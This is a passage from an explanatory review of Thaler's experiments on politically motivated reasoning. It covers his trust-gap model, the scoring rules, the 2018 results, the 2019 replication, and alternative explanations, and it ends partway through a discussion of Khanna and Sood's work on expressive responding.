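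The motive function *m* measures how attractive each possibility is to the person. The parameter *φ*, which Thaler calls susceptibility, measures how much this attractiveness affects their beliefs. If *φ* is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

Walter has no feelings about True News or Fake News as such, only about the murder rate. If "greater than" comes from True News, the rate is above 57. If "less than" comes from Fake News, the rate is also above 57, so Walter finds these two possibilities equally attractive. Let *Δ* be how much more attractive he finds a rate above 57 than one below it. After "greater than", he would like the source to be True News, and the term in brackets is *Δ*. After "less than", he would like it to be Fake News, and the term is −*Δ*. Since the logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1 is zero, this leaves

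$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \varphi\Delta \ \text{ after “greater than”}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \varphi\Delta \ \text{ after “less than”}$$

If *φΔ* is 0.18, which means *M* is 1.2, and Walter thinks the two sources are equally likely, his assessment will be 54.5% after "greater than" and 45.5% after "less than". This 9-point gap is about the size of the one Thaler found. Thaler assumes that *Δ* has the same size and the opposite sign for a Democrat with equally strong feelings.

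The gap depends only on the product *φΔ*. A person with a susceptibility *φ* of 0.09 and a *Δ* of 2 gives the same answers as one with a *φ* of 0.36 and a *Δ* of 0.5, although the first cares more about the murder rate and is less swayed by what they want to be true. Thaler acknowledges that the design cannot separate the size of the bias from the strength of the motive. If strong partisans show a larger gap than moderates, they may be worse at setting their wishes aside, or they may have stronger wishes.

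This matters for one use Thaler suggests, testing whether a treatment can reduce people's susceptibility to motivated reasoning. A course on reasoning might halve the trust gap either by teaching people to discount their wishes or by making them care less about politics, and the news assessments would look the same in both cases.

Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, uses the model in reverse, to find out which questions evoke a motive. A gap requires both susceptibility and a question whose answer the person cares about. People who show a gap on political questions must be susceptible, so if they show no gap on another subject, that subject must not evoke a motive. One of his questions asks what percentage of children with a form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. The argument assumes that a person is equally susceptible on every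 subject. If people were more susceptible in politics than elsewhere, they could care deeply about whether these children survive and still show no gap.

### Which answer does each party prefer?

To label a message as pro-party or anti-party, Thaler has to assume which answer each party's supporters want to be true. The table lists these assumptions for his nine political topics.

| Topic | Question | Democrats prefer | Republicans prefer | Correct answer |
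|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime under Obama | US murders per million people in 2016 (54 in 2008) | Lower | Higher | 53 |
| Upward mobility | Share of Americans born into the poorest fifth of families in 1980–85 who left that group as adults | Lower | Higher | 64.9% |
| Racial discrimination | Share of job applicants with Black-sounding names who got a call back (9.65% for white-sounding names) | Lower | Higher | 6.45% |
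| Gender | High school girls' average maths grade (3.04 for boys) | Higher | Lower | 3.15 |
| Refugees | Violent crimes per 100,000 people in Germany in 2017 (224.0 in 2014) | Lower | Higher | 228.2 |
| Climate change | Share of scientists who think it is mostly due to human activity | Higher | Lower | 87% |
| Gun laws | Homicides a year in Australia after its 1996 gun law (319.8 before) | Lower | Higher | 318.6 |
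| Media | Share of journalists with a party affiliation who are Republicans | Higher | Lower | 19.8% |
| Party performance | One party's average score in the experiment, given the other's | Democrats ahead | Republicans ahead | Democrats 72.44, Republicans 70.83 |

On a tenth topic, participants guess how many of 100 other people they outscored. Thaler assumes that everyone, whatever their party, wants this number to be high.

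He classifies participants by asking them to rate each party from 0 to 100. Anyone who rates the Republican Party higher counts as a Republican supporter, and the difference between the ratings measures how partisan the person is. Most of his analyses leave out people who rate the parties equally.

Some of the assumed preferences are more convincing than others. It is easy to see why a Republican might want crime to have risen under Obama, but less obvious that Republicans want girls to get lower maths grades or that Democrats want poor children to have stayed poor. Thaler reasons that these answers would support each party's position on discrimination or taxes, but a person can favour a policy and still hope that the problem it addresses is small.

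Thaler therefore describes the experiment as a joint test of two claims: that people are susceptible to their motives, and that they want to believe what he assumes they do. A reliably positive gap supports both claims. Bayesians who report their true medians show no gap, even if Thaler is wrong about their wishes, and susceptible people whose preferences he has backwards show a negative one. Finding no gap is harder to interpret, because people may be unsusceptible, they may not care about the answer, or supporters of the same party may want different answers, so that their effects cancel out.

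This reasoning requires the researcher to choose the directions before looking at the data, because otherwise a chance difference could be mistaken for a motive. Thaler entered the 2018 experiment in a public registry in May 2020, nearly two years after he ran it, so the entry doesn't prove what he assumed beforehand. But he had preregistered his main political hypotheses for a replication in 2019.

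The model also offers a test that does not depend on party. If Walter's guess is too high, past wishful thinking about the murder rate may be the reason. People who guess too high are therefore more likely to want a high answer, and people who guess too low are more likely to want a low one. Fake News always points away from the correct answer, so people who guessed too high are told that the answer is higher still. Motivated reasoners should therefore trust Fake News more than True News. A Bayesian should trust them equally, because he cannot tell which way his own guess is wrong. If people instead noticed mistakes in their guesses when they saw the question again, they would trust True News more.

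### Neutral questions and the stated odds

Three other questions have no political content. Two ask for the latitude and longitude of the geographic centre of the continental United States, and the third asks participants to guess a number that a computer will draw at random between 0 and 100. Thaler assumes that nobody cares about these answers, so participants' assessments of neutral messages show how they judge the sources when no motive is involved.

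This baseline is useful because people in these experiments tend to give True News a probability above 50%. Suppose participants trust pro-party news at 62% and anti-party news at 53%. Compared with 50%, they seem to trust both kinds too much. But if they trust neutral messages at 57%, they appear to trust pro-party news more than they otherwise would and anti-party news less. The trust gap is 9 points in either case, so measuring it does not require a neutral baseline.

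Thaler told a random third of participants that True News and Fake News were equally likely, and gave the rest no odds. The Bayesian prediction of no gap holds for any odds, so he did not need to tell anyone. People who aren't told the odds have to form their own view of how common Fake News is, which might influence their answers in ways the model leaves out, while people who are told may anchor on 50% and hide what they really think. The gap was almost identical in the two groups, so neither problem seems to explain it. In his later experiments on good news, Thaler gave everyone the odds.

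Before the twelfth message, the half of the sample who made no second guesses stated how many points, from −25 to 25, they would give up to see the message instead of a black bar. A Bayesian should answer zero, because the message cannot help anyone identify its source. Participants put a positive value on seeing it, which suggests that they thought it was informative.

The design also relies on participants understanding the instructions. To check this, one of the 14 questions asks what year it is, and participants then see a message stating whether their answer is correct. Thaler's main analysis excludes the 24% of participants who failed this or similar checks, for example by not being certain that a plainly true message came from True News.

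### How Thaler pays for each answer

Participants earn up to 100 points for each answer. For the median, they lose one point for each unit of error, so Walter earns 96 for guessing 57 when the answer is 53.

The scoring rule for the bounds is similar, but the penalties are unequal. A participant loses three points for each unit the answer is above their upper bound, but only one point for each unit it is below. Raising the bound by one unit therefore gains three points in the first case and loses one in the second. These balance when the answer is three times as likely to be below the bound as above it, so the best upper bound is the 75th percentile of the participant's beliefs. The penalties are reversed for the lower bound, so the best lower bound is the 25th percentile. Walter earns 89 points for his upper bound of 64, which is 11 units too high, and 99 points for his lower bound of 52,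 which is one unit too low.

The quadratic scoring rule determines the points for news assessments, and participants see a table of the points for each option. The last column below adds the expected score of someone who privately believes there is a 60% chance of True News.

| Reported chance of True News | Points if it was True News | Points if it was Fake News | Expected points for a belief of 60% |
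|---|---|---|---|
| 0/10 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 4/10 | 64 | 84 | 72 |
| 5/10 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 6/10 | 84 | 64 | 76 |
| 7/10 | 91 | 51 | 75 |
| 8/10 | 96 | 36 | 72 |
| 10/10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

At the end, the computer converts each participant's average points into a chance of winning the $10 bonus. An average of 90 points gives a chance of 90 in 1,000, or 9%. Everyone who finishes also receives $3.

Honest answers earn the most on average, but the stakes are very small. Someone who believes 60% and reports 70% expects to lose one point on that page. This costs them less than a tenth of a cent once points are averaged over all the pages and converted into a chance of the bonus. A partisan who enjoyed calling hostile messages fake could do so at almost no cost, so the payment alone is weak protection against expressive responding.

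The incentive to report an accurate median also varies between questions, because the rule measures distance in each question's own units. On the question about maths grades, which run from 0 to 4, even a guess of 0 earns almost 97 points. Participants therefore have little financial reason to think carefully about their median on that question, even though the Bayesian prediction depends on it.

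Thaler also tells participants at the start that they must view a page with all the correct answers before they are paid. He does this to discourage self-deception, since a comforting belief about the murder rate will last only until the end of the experiment.

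## What did the median experiments find?

In June 2018, Thaler's participants gave pro-party news an average 62.0% chance of coming from True News, compared with 52.9% for anti-party news. The trust gap was 9.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. Bayesians who reported their true medians would have shown no gap, and one this large would almost never arise by chance.

Of the 1,387 people who started the experiment, 1,300 finished and 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Among these, 627 preferred the Democratic Party, 270 preferred the Republican Party and 90 rated the two equally. The 897 people with a preference gave 7,902 assessments of political news. Thaler's main estimate compares each person's answers only with their other answers, which controls for some people being more trusting than others. The gap is 8.8 points on this measure and falls to 7.1 when he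 includes the people who failed the checks, as one would expect if inattentive people answer partly at random.

### How big is a nine-point gap?

On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, participants put the average chance that a message came from True News at 57.9%. They trusted pro-party news about 4 points more than this and anti-party news about 5 points less. Motives therefore seem to raise trust in welcome messages and lower trust in unwelcome ones by similar amounts. Average trust in all political news was 57.4%, almost the same as for neutral news, so politics did not make participants more suspicious overall.

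Even the participants who knew that the two sources were equally likely gave True News a 57% chance on average. Thaler suggests that they may have ignored the stated odds, or that people may generally want to believe the messages they receive.

Thaler also estimates the gap in log odds, the scale on which his model adds a motive to the evidence. The estimate is 0.453, and

$$e^{0.453} \approx 1.57$$

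so the odds that participants gave to True News were about 1.6 times higher after pro-party news than after anti-party news. In the model, a motive multiplies the odds by *M* after pro-party news and divides them by *M* after anti-party news. The ratio of 1.57 is therefore *M* squared, and *M* is about 1.25. The averages of 62.0% and 52.9% imply a somewhat lower ratio, 1.45, because log odds give more weight to answers near 0% and 100%. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so Thaler replaced them with 2.5% and 97.5%.

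A motive of this size should show up in experiments where people know how accurate each signal is. If each signal were 75% accurate, an *M* of 1.25 would make people weight good news 0.41 more than bad news, and a comparison as precise as Hill's could detect a difference of 0.24. Yet Tappin and colleagues found little partisan bias with such signals. This may be because the statements they used avoided entrenched issues. People may also find it harder to believe what they like when they know how accurate a message is.

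The gap is an average over very erratic answers. The direction of the news, the topic, the round and participants' demographic characteristics together account for only 5% of the variation in assessments, so one answer cannot identify a biased participant. For any level of trust, participants rated a larger share of pro-party messages than of anti-party messages above that level, so the gap does not come only from a few people who dismissed all anti-party news.

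The gap was larger among stronger partisans. With partisanship on a scale from 0 to 1, Thaler estimates that

$$\text{trust gap} = 4.1 + 9.9 \times \text{partisanship}$$

in percentage points. Someone who rates one party at 60 out of 100 and the other at 50 has a predicted gap of 5 points, while someone who rates them at 100 and 0 has a predicted gap of 14. The average partisanship was 0.48.

The evidence for this relationship is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Among participants who knew that the sources were equally likely, the slope was 4.9 (standard error 3.5), which could easily be due to chance. Among the others, it was 13.1 (standard error 2.7). But the difference between the groups was too small to rule out a common slope, and the first group was smaller and gave a less precise estimate.

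### Which topics showed a gap?

Thaler found a statistically significant gap on eight of the nine political topics, each at the strict 0.001 level. The exception was probably the question about journalists' party affiliations. Thaler leaves it out of his list of topics that showed politically motivated reasoning, and the gap on it was also not significant when he repeated the experiment.

Participants' first guesses suggest that Thaler was mostly right about what each party's supporters would like to be true. The table gives the average guesses on eight topics before anyone saw a message. Thaler replaced the most extreme answers with less extreme ones before averaging.

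| Question | Republicans' average guess | Democrats' average guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US murders per million people in 2016 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 53 |
| Share of children who left the poorest fifth | 30.2% | 22.2% | 64.9% |
| Call-backs for applicants with Black-sounding names | 12.3% | 8.1% | 6.45% |
| Girls' average maths grade | 3.06 | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| Violent crimes per 100,000 people in Germany | 287.6 | 239.0 | 228.2 |
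| Scientists who think climate change is mostly human-caused | 75.2% | 85.4% | 87% |
| Homicides a year in Australia after its gun law | 230.0 | 184.5 | 318.6 |
| Republicans among journalists with a party | 36.7% | 41.9% | 19.8% |

On every question, the parties' guesses differed in the direction Thaler had assumed. The same was true of the parties' scores in the experiment. Supporters of each party guessed their own party's average score to within a point, but their guesses for the other party were 8 or 9 points too low.

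Guesses about girls' maths grades differed by only 0.03 of a grade point between the parties, which could be due to chance, yet participants still showed a trust gap. A survey that asked only for beliefs would have shown almost no partisan difference and missed this reaction to the message, which the median design detected.

Partisan preferences also cannot explain some large errors in the guesses. Republicans supposedly want upward mobility to be high, but they guessed 30% when the answer was 65%.

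### Why did participants trust Fake News more than True News?

Participants trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News on political topics, with a standard error of 0.6. On neutral topics, if anything, they trusted True News slightly more.

Thaler's model predicts this pattern if wishes helped to cause people's errors, because the false message is then more often the welcome one. The size of the effect depends on how often people's errors lean towards the answer they want. Call this share *s*, and let *G* be the gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages. Fake News sends a welcome message with probability *s*, and True News does so with probability 1 − *s*, so

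$$\text{trust in Fake News} - \text{trust in True News} = (2s-1)\,G$$

If wishes had nothing to do with errors, *s* would be one half and participants would trust both sources equally.

Thaler's estimates imply that about two-thirds of participants' errors leaned towards their party. The gap between pro-party and anti-party news is 7.7 points after he accounts for whether each message was true. With these figures, the formula gives a difference of about 2.5 points between Fake News and True News. The other 3.4 points of the difference remain after he accounts for each message's political direction.

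Thaler explains this remainder by arguing that supporters of the same party do not all want the same answers. Some Democrats may hope that most poor children escape poverty, although he classifies that answer as pro-Republican. If their hopes lead them to guess too high, the false message suits them even though it counts as anti-party news. This is plausible, but he infers these wishes from the pattern of errors and does not measure them separately. The evidence for the party part of the effect is stronger because participants reported their own party preferences.

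These results don't mean that people usually find false news more convincing than true news. In Angelucci and Prat's quiz, people picked the true story over the false one 82% of the time. They could use what they knew about the month's events, whereas Thaler's participants had already used their knowledge to make their guesses and had nothing left to judge the source by. In that situation, even a weak motive can make the false source look more reliable. Thaler also considers the preference for Fake News specific to uninformative messages. He predicts more generally that people with a directional motive trust false news more than a Bayesian would.

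### Did the messages change people's estimates?

Half the participants made a second guess. Thaler scores these guesses as 1 if they moved in the direction of the message, −1 if they moved against it and 0 if they didn't change. The average score was 0.66, so people usually followed the message.

The score was 0.122 higher for pro-party messages than for anti-party ones, with a standard error of 0.021. A difference of this size would arise if 12 more people in every hundred followed a pro-party message instead of keeping their original guess.

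Trust in the source accounts for almost all of this difference. People who put the chance that their message came from True News 10 percentage points higher scored about 0.11 higher, so a 9-point gap in trust should produce a difference of about 0.10. When Thaler compares people who trusted their messages equally, the effect of party direction shrinks to 0.018, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants seem to have followed pro-party messages more often because they believed them more.

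Thaler then looks at whether the messages moved participants' beliefs further apart. He calls a message polarising if it points away from the average guess of all participants, such as "greater than" for someone whose guess is already above average. Participants' scores were 0.061 higher (standard error 0.019) for polarising messages than for messages that pointed towards the average. He concludes that people's beliefs can polarise even when the messages they receive contain no useful information.

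The party effect accounts for much of this polarisation. Partisans' guesses tend to be on their own party's side of the average, so a message that pushes them further from it is often pro-party news. When Thaler includes both effects in one analysis, the party effect barely changes, at 0.114, but the effect of polarising messages falls to 0.032 and could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that participants moved towards their party's side more often than away from it. But Thaler's scoring doesn't include how far they moved, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the disagreement widened.

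### Lower scores and misplaced confidence

A participant who answered "5/10" every time would have earned 75 points on every news page. Over most of the experiment, participants averaged about 66. They lost points by drawing conclusions from uninformative messages.

Suppose the sources are equally likely and a participant reports an 80% chance of True News. She expects to earn 84 points on average, because she thinks she has learned something. In fact she will earn 96 points half the time and 36 the other half, an average of 66. For any news assessment *a*,

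$$\text{points expected} = 75 + 100\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad \text{points earned on average} = 75 - 100\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

As a participant's answer moves further from 50%, she expects to do better but actually does worse. Thaler uses this to argue that motivated reasoning can make people overconfident about their own performance.

Motives explain only part of the lost points. Participants also scored below 75 on neutral topics, where they had no reason to prefer either message, and they scored about 4 points lower on political topics. Under the scoring rule, trusting Fake News 6 points more than True News lowers the score by an average of 3 points, so this could account for most of the difference between political and neutral topics. Even if participants had lost 9 points on every page of the experiment, their expected bonus would have fallen by only nine cents.

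Participants were also overconfident about their lower and upper bounds, which should contain the correct answer half the time. On political topics, the bounds contained it 46.6% of the time (44.2% for stronger partisans and 48.8% for moderates).

In Thaler's model, a motive shifts the range of answers that a person considers likely without widening it, so the truth falls outside the person's bounds more often. If beliefs follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations is enough to reduce how often the bounds contain the truth from 50% to 46.6%. Participants were overconfident on only some questions. Their bounds contained the answer to the random-number question 54.6% of the time, and they were also somewhat too cautious about latitude and longitude.

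The comparison with neutral topics is weak evidence of a motive, because widely shared misinformation can mislead everyone about a political fact. Members of both parties badly underestimated upward mobility, for example. A neutral question can be much easier, such as giving good bounds for a random number between 0 and 100, which anyone can work out are 25 and 75. The difference between partisans and moderates is more informative, although partisans may have seen more one-sided news before the experiment.

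Thaler also tests how well people's reactions to the messages predict their original beliefs. He combines each person's guesses into a single measure of how pro-Republican their beliefs were, and compares it with how much more they trusted pro-Republican news than pro-Democratic news. This difference in trust accounts for 13% of the variation in beliefs (a correlation of 0.36). Age, gender, race, education, income, religion and how the person's state voted in 2016 together account for 7%.

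This fits the idea that the same motives had already influenced people's beliefs before they took part. But Republicans may hold pro-Republican beliefs for many other reasons, including the news they read, and party preference could then make those beliefs correlate with trust in the messages. The 13% therefore measures how well trust predicts beliefs, but motives may have caused more or less of the disagreement than that. Each person judged only about nine political messages, so random variation in their answers probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

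### The 2019 replication

Thaler registered his hypotheses in advance and repeated the experiment on 8 and 9 July 2019 with a new sample from Mechanical Turk. The participants were the control group in an experiment on reducing motivated reasoning. After exclusions, 1,050 remained, and the 982 who preferred one party gave 5,314 assessments of political news. Thaler added questions on wage growth and health care, slightly changed the questions on six of the political topics, and left out the neutral questions.

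The trust gap appeared again. If there were no real gap, chance would produce an overall result at least this large less than one time in a thousand. The gap was again larger among stronger partisans, and participants again trusted Fake News more than True News. The trust gap was 7.1 points on questions with exactly the original wording and 3.5 points on the others. The table compares the two experiments, with standard errors in brackets.

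| Result | June 2018 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust gap, original wording | 8.8 points (0.6) | 7.1 points (1.2) |
| Trust gap, new or altered questions | Not asked | 3.5 points (1.0) |
| Increase in second-guess score for pro-party messages | 0.122 (0.021) | 0.038 (0.020) |
| Increase in second-guess score for polarising messages | 0.061 (0.019) | 0.040 (0.019) |
| Bounds that contained the answer, political topics | 46.6% (0.6) | 44.1% (0.8) |

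In the 2022 working paper, the table meant to show the replication's trust gaps repeats the 2018 estimates, apparently by mistake. The correct figures are in the accompanying text.

The fall from 8.8 to 7.1 points on the original questions is within the margin of error, so this part of the replication was a clear success. The difference between 7.1 and 3.5 is harder to attribute to chance. People may have cared less about the answers to the new and altered questions, or Thaler may have been less accurate in predicting which answers they wanted. Either way, the nine-point gap is specific to one set of questions, and someone who chose different political facts could reasonably expect a gap about half that size.

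Among the original questions, the gap was significant at the 0.05 level for climate change, racial discrimination, refugees, gun laws and party performance. It was not significant for crime under Obama, girls' maths grades or the party affiliations of journalists. Thaler does not include upward mobility in either list. The replication had fewer assessments per topic than the 2018 experiment, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that a topic evokes no motive. Still, the results for crime and maths grades now depend mainly on the 2018 data.

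The result for second guesses was much weaker. Participants were only slightly more likely to follow pro-party messages, and the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055). The difference was 0.057 on questions with the original wording, about half the 2018 figure, and 0.020 on the others. Some decline was to be expected, because a smaller gap in trust should lead to a smaller gap in how often people follow the messages. Participants were significantly more likely to follow polarising messages. As in 2018, both differences disappeared once Thaler accounted for trust in the source.

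Participants again scored about 66 points on political news, below the 75 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their bounds were again too narrow, but the evidence that partisans were more overconfident than moderates was only suggestive this time (*p* = 0.066). Participants also overestimated their rank against 100 earlier participants by 7.2 percentiles, a result that Thaler had not registered in advance.

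One researcher ran both experiments, recruiting participants from the same online marketplace and reusing many of the same questions. Other researchers can check the calculations with the files in *Data and Code* (Thaler, 2024). Another team would need to recruit a different sample and choose its own political facts to find out how much the size of the gap depends on his choices.

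## Could something other than a motive produce the gap?

The prediction that a Bayesian will show no gap holds only if the person's guess is their true median. Partisans whose guesses are slightly wrong in a consistent direction will show a gap even if they follow Bayes' rule perfectly.

Suppose a participant thinks the two sources are equally likely, and gives probability *q* to the answer being on the pro-party side of their guess. They then expect True News to send a pro-party message with probability *q*, and Fake News to send one with probability 1 − *q*. By Bayes' rule,

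$$P(\text{True News}\mid\text{pro-party}) = q, \qquad P(\text{True News}\mid\text{anti-party}) = 1-q, \qquad \text{trust gap} = 2q-1$$

A gap of 9 points therefore requires a *q* of only 54.5%. The gap is almost the same for someone who starts out trusting True News more. With the same *q* and a 57.5% prior for True News, a Bayesian would trust pro-party news at 62% and anti-party news at 53%. These are almost exactly the averages that Thaler found, so the averages alone cannot show whether a motive or a mistaken guess produced them.

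Walter guessed a murder rate of 57 per million, with bounds of 52 and 64. If his true median is just over 58, he believes there is about a 54.5% chance that the rate is above 57. An error of about one murder per million is therefore enough to produce the gap. Walter has almost no financial reason to avoid this error, because entering 57 instead of 58 lowers his expected score on that guess by about a twentieth of a point out of 100.

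But errors would produce an average gap only if they tended to go in the same direction. A participant with a *q* of 60% shows a gap of 20 points and one with a *q* of 40% shows a gap of −20, so random mistakes cancel out. Partisans would have to state guesses that were, on average, less favourable to their party than their real beliefs.

### Means, medians and lopsided beliefs

Some participants may not understand what a median is and may instead report the average of the answers they consider possible. The two numbers are the same if a person's beliefs are symmetric. If the beliefs have a long tail on one side, the average is closer to that tail than the median is.

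Suppose a Democrat thinks that about 8% of applicants with Black-sounding names got a callback. She knows that the figure cannot be below zero but could be well above 8%. If her beliefs follow a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.7, about 54.4% of the probability is below the mean. If she reports the mean, she should therefore trust the message "less than", which suits her party, about 9 percentage points more than "greater than".

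Hedging has a similar effect. A participant who worries about a very low score will protect against the largest possible error by moving the guess towards the longer tail.

But a Republican with equally lopsided beliefs would make the same mistake, and for him "less than" is the unwelcome message. The two groups' gaps would therefore partly cancel out. Because Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one in the sample, about 40% of the Democrats' gap would remain, or 3.5 points in this example.

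Thaler uses the upper and lower bounds to check for this problem. On political questions, 32% of guesses were exactly halfway between the two bounds, which suggests symmetric beliefs. The trust gap was 9.9 points for these guesses and 8.3 points for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If participants had reported averages or hedged against large errors, the gap should have been smaller where beliefs were symmetric. It was not, which is good evidence against both explanations.

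Symmetric bounds are weaker evidence that participants did not deliberately moderate their guesses. Someone who enters 57 with bounds of 52 and 62 may have chosen the guess first, then added and subtracted five. If he really believed 58 but wanted to sound reasonable, he would have moved all three numbers, and his beliefs would still look symmetric.

Thaler answers that people who shade their guesses towards the average guess should do so on every subject. They would then trust Fake News more than True News on neutral topics as well as political ones, because Fake News would more often agree with what they really thought. People did not trust Fake News more on neutral topics. This rules out a general habit of moderating guesses, but people may moderate only their political guesses, since guessing that the centre of the United States is at 45 degrees north doesn't risk making them sound like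 extremists.

### Thinking again on the second screen

Participants may also change their minds between the guess and the news assessment simply because they see the question twice. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine experiments in which 8,465 people guessed quantities, such as the percentage of survey respondents who were more interested in politics than in sports, and then had to make a second, different guess. Before the second guess, about half of them, chosen at random, had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low.

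In the first five experiments, people who just guessed again moved in the right direction 52% to 64% of the time, while those who first had to choose a direction did so 49% to 57% of the time. Second guesses therefore tend to move slightly towards the truth, and choosing a direction first weakens or removes this tendency. If this were the only effect on the second screen, participants would have trusted True News a little more than Fake News. They did so, if anything, on neutral topics, but on political topics they trusted Fake News more.

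On political questions, though, a Republican might still guess 57 in a hurry, then recall several reports of rising crime when he sees the question again. Thaler acknowledges that this could reconcile his results with Bayesian updating. He replies that participants spent 14.6 seconds on the page for pro-party news and 14.8 seconds for anti-party news, so they did not think longer about welcome news.

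The response times are evidence against the idea that people examine unwelcome messages for longer, but they do not rule out motivated reasoning. A participant could think for the same time after either message and still shift his judgement in his party's favour both times, trusting the welcome message more and the unwelcome one less.

The neutral questions are poor controls for this explanation too. Most people have few facts about latitude to recall, and nobody can recall anything relevant about a number that a computer hasn't drawn yet. A better control would be a question on which people have heard a lot of one-sided information but have no preferred answer.

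Even if further thought does favour a person's own party, a motive could be the reason. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people search their memories selectively for support, and Thaler notes that seeing the second page may itself evoke the motive. But a person who searches fairly will also find mostly pro-party facts if those are the ones they have heard. The gap would then come from the news they read before the experiment.

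### Choosing a side differs from making an estimate

People may give an honest estimate and then answer differently when they have to compare that estimate with the truth. Research on sports betting shows how this can happen. A bookmaker's point spread is the margin by which the stronger team must win for a bet on it to pay. Most people have a quick intuition that the stronger team will win. In *Intuitive Confidence*, Simmons and Nelson (2006) found that people bet on the stronger team against the spread more often than on the weaker team, even when both bets were equally good. They suggest that people feel confident in an intuition because it comes to mind easily.

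*Intuitive biases in choice versus estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a later experiment in which football fans wagered more than $20,000 over a season. The fans favoured the stronger teams even when they knew the spreads were unfair to those teams, and this bias grew as the season went on. But when fans estimated the winning margin instead of choosing a side, their predictions were unbiased.

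Thaler's participants also make an estimate first and then judge a comparison, so Walter may put more trust in "greater than 57" simply because it fits his belief that crime rose. If strong partisans have stronger intuitions of this kind, that would also explain why the gap is larger among them.

Gaertig and Simmons's experiments are a closer comparison than the betting studies because participants judged their own guesses. In the first five, most of the correct answers were moderate. People who had to choose a direction moved further from the middle of the scale 40% to 50% of the time, so they did not generally favour the more extreme side. In the sixth, half the questions had extreme answers, such as the percentage of people who had tried bungee jumping (5%). Having to choose a direction made people more inclined to guess further towards the extreme, and this effect was much larger on these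 questions than on the others. Intuition could therefore contribute to the gap on topics with extreme answers, such as climate change and call-back rates.

Intuitions explain the gap on refugees less well. On average, even Democrats guessed that violent crime in Germany rose after the refugees arrived. If most of them shared that intuition, they should have found "greater than" more convincing, although it is anti-party news for them. Republicans would have leaned the same way, towards their party. Because the sample had so many more Democrats, the overall gap would have been negative unless the Republicans' lean was more than twice as strong as the Democrats'. Thaler found a positive gap on this topic in both experiments. The averages may hide many Democrats who thought crime had fallen, but the result is some evidence that wishes matter separately from intuitions.

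### Misreading "Fake News"

Participants may not have accepted the experiment's definition of Fake News as a source that is always wrong. Bayesian participants would still show no gap if they merely thought it was sometimes right. But they would show one without any motive if they took "Fake News" to mean news biased against their party.

A small misunderstanding of this kind would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the sources are equally likely but expects Fake News to send anti-party messages 59% of the time. She will trust pro-party news at 55% and anti-party news at 46%, a gap of 9 points, even if her guess is her true median.

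Thaler tests this with the second guesses. He argues that someone who expects Fake News to be hostile should find a friendly message from it especially informative. At the same level of trust in the source, that person should therefore follow pro-party messages more often. Participants did not do so to any significant extent. Thaler says the data are too imprecise to rule out that some people saw Fake News as biased.

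The test also cannot detect every misunderstanding of the instructions. It works if people think Fake News is a slanted outlet that reports good news about their party only when it is true. But suppose they think it sends anti-party messages 59% of the time, whatever the truth is. A message from Fake News then gives no information about the answer. Someone who is 60% sure that a message came from True News should therefore be 80% sure that it is correct (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), whether it is pro-party or anti-party. Thaler's test would find no difference even if everyone had misunderstood the instructions in this way.

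The comprehension check is better evidence, because participants were unlikely to pass it without understanding that Fake News never tells the truth. They may still have forgotten this by the time they reached the political questions. But they also trusted welcome news about their own scores more than unwelcome news, which bias against a party does not explain. A hostile reading of "Fake News" could explain part of the political gap, but probably not all of it.

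### Linked rounds and strategic guesses

Someone who has just received several pro-party messages might expect the next one to be different, or decide that pro-party messages are usually true. Thaler told participants that the computer chose the source separately for each question, and they seem to have believed this. Each additional pro-party message in earlier rounds changed trust in the current message by about 0.1 percentage points (standard error 0.2). The trust gap stayed at 8.7 points after he accounted for earlier messages.

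Participants could also earn more by deliberately guessing badly. Suppose someone thinks every answer from 0 to 20 is equally likely. If she guesses 10, she expects to earn 95 points for the guess and 75 for the news assessment. If she guesses 20, she expects only 90 points for the guess, but she is sure that the answer is lower, so she will identify the source correctly and earn 100 for the assessment.

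Strategic guessing and linked rounds can both be set aside as explanations for the gap. In the first round, nobody knew that a news page would follow the guess. If participants had then learned to guess badly on purpose to make the news easier to assess, their guesses would have become worse and their assessments better. Instead, both scores barely changed. Guesses earned 76.2 points in the first round and 75.9 afterwards, while assessments earned 67.2 and then 66.4. If even a tenth of participants had started guessing strategically, the average assessment score would have risen by about 3 points, which the data rule out. To produce a gap, they would also have needed to choose bad guesses on the anti-party side.

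### Did participants mean what they said?

Expressive responding (answering to show party loyalty) would produce a trust gap only if it affected the news assessments. If it affected the guesses, it would have the opposite effect. A Republican who believes the murder rate is 57 but enters 62 to make a point thinks the answer is probably below his guess. If he then judges the message honestly, he will trust anti-party news more.

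Thaler argues that an expressive Bayesian has already given his party's preferred answer in his first guess, so he has no reason to move further in that direction. Because participants followed pro-party messages more often, Thaler concludes that they sincerely trusted those messages more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a person who enjoys supporting his party can do so again in the second guess. Both answers are also entered on the same page, so anyone who has just called a message true may change his guess to be consistent. The evidence from second guesses was also much weaker in the 2019 replication.

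Paying people for accuracy often reduces expressive answers. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, cite two earlier studies in which accuracy incentives reduced partisan differences in factual answers by as much as half. They then ran three experiments to test whether people misread unwelcome data or only misreport it.

Khanna and Sood showed participants a table of made-up results about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Cities with a ban therefore did worse, although someone who looked only at the largest number might conclude the opposite. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels for rising and falling crime swapped. After the table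 disappeared, the researchers offered a random half of participants ten cents for correctly reporting which conclusion the data supported.

The table combines their first two experiments and includes only people who did well on a short test of numeracy.

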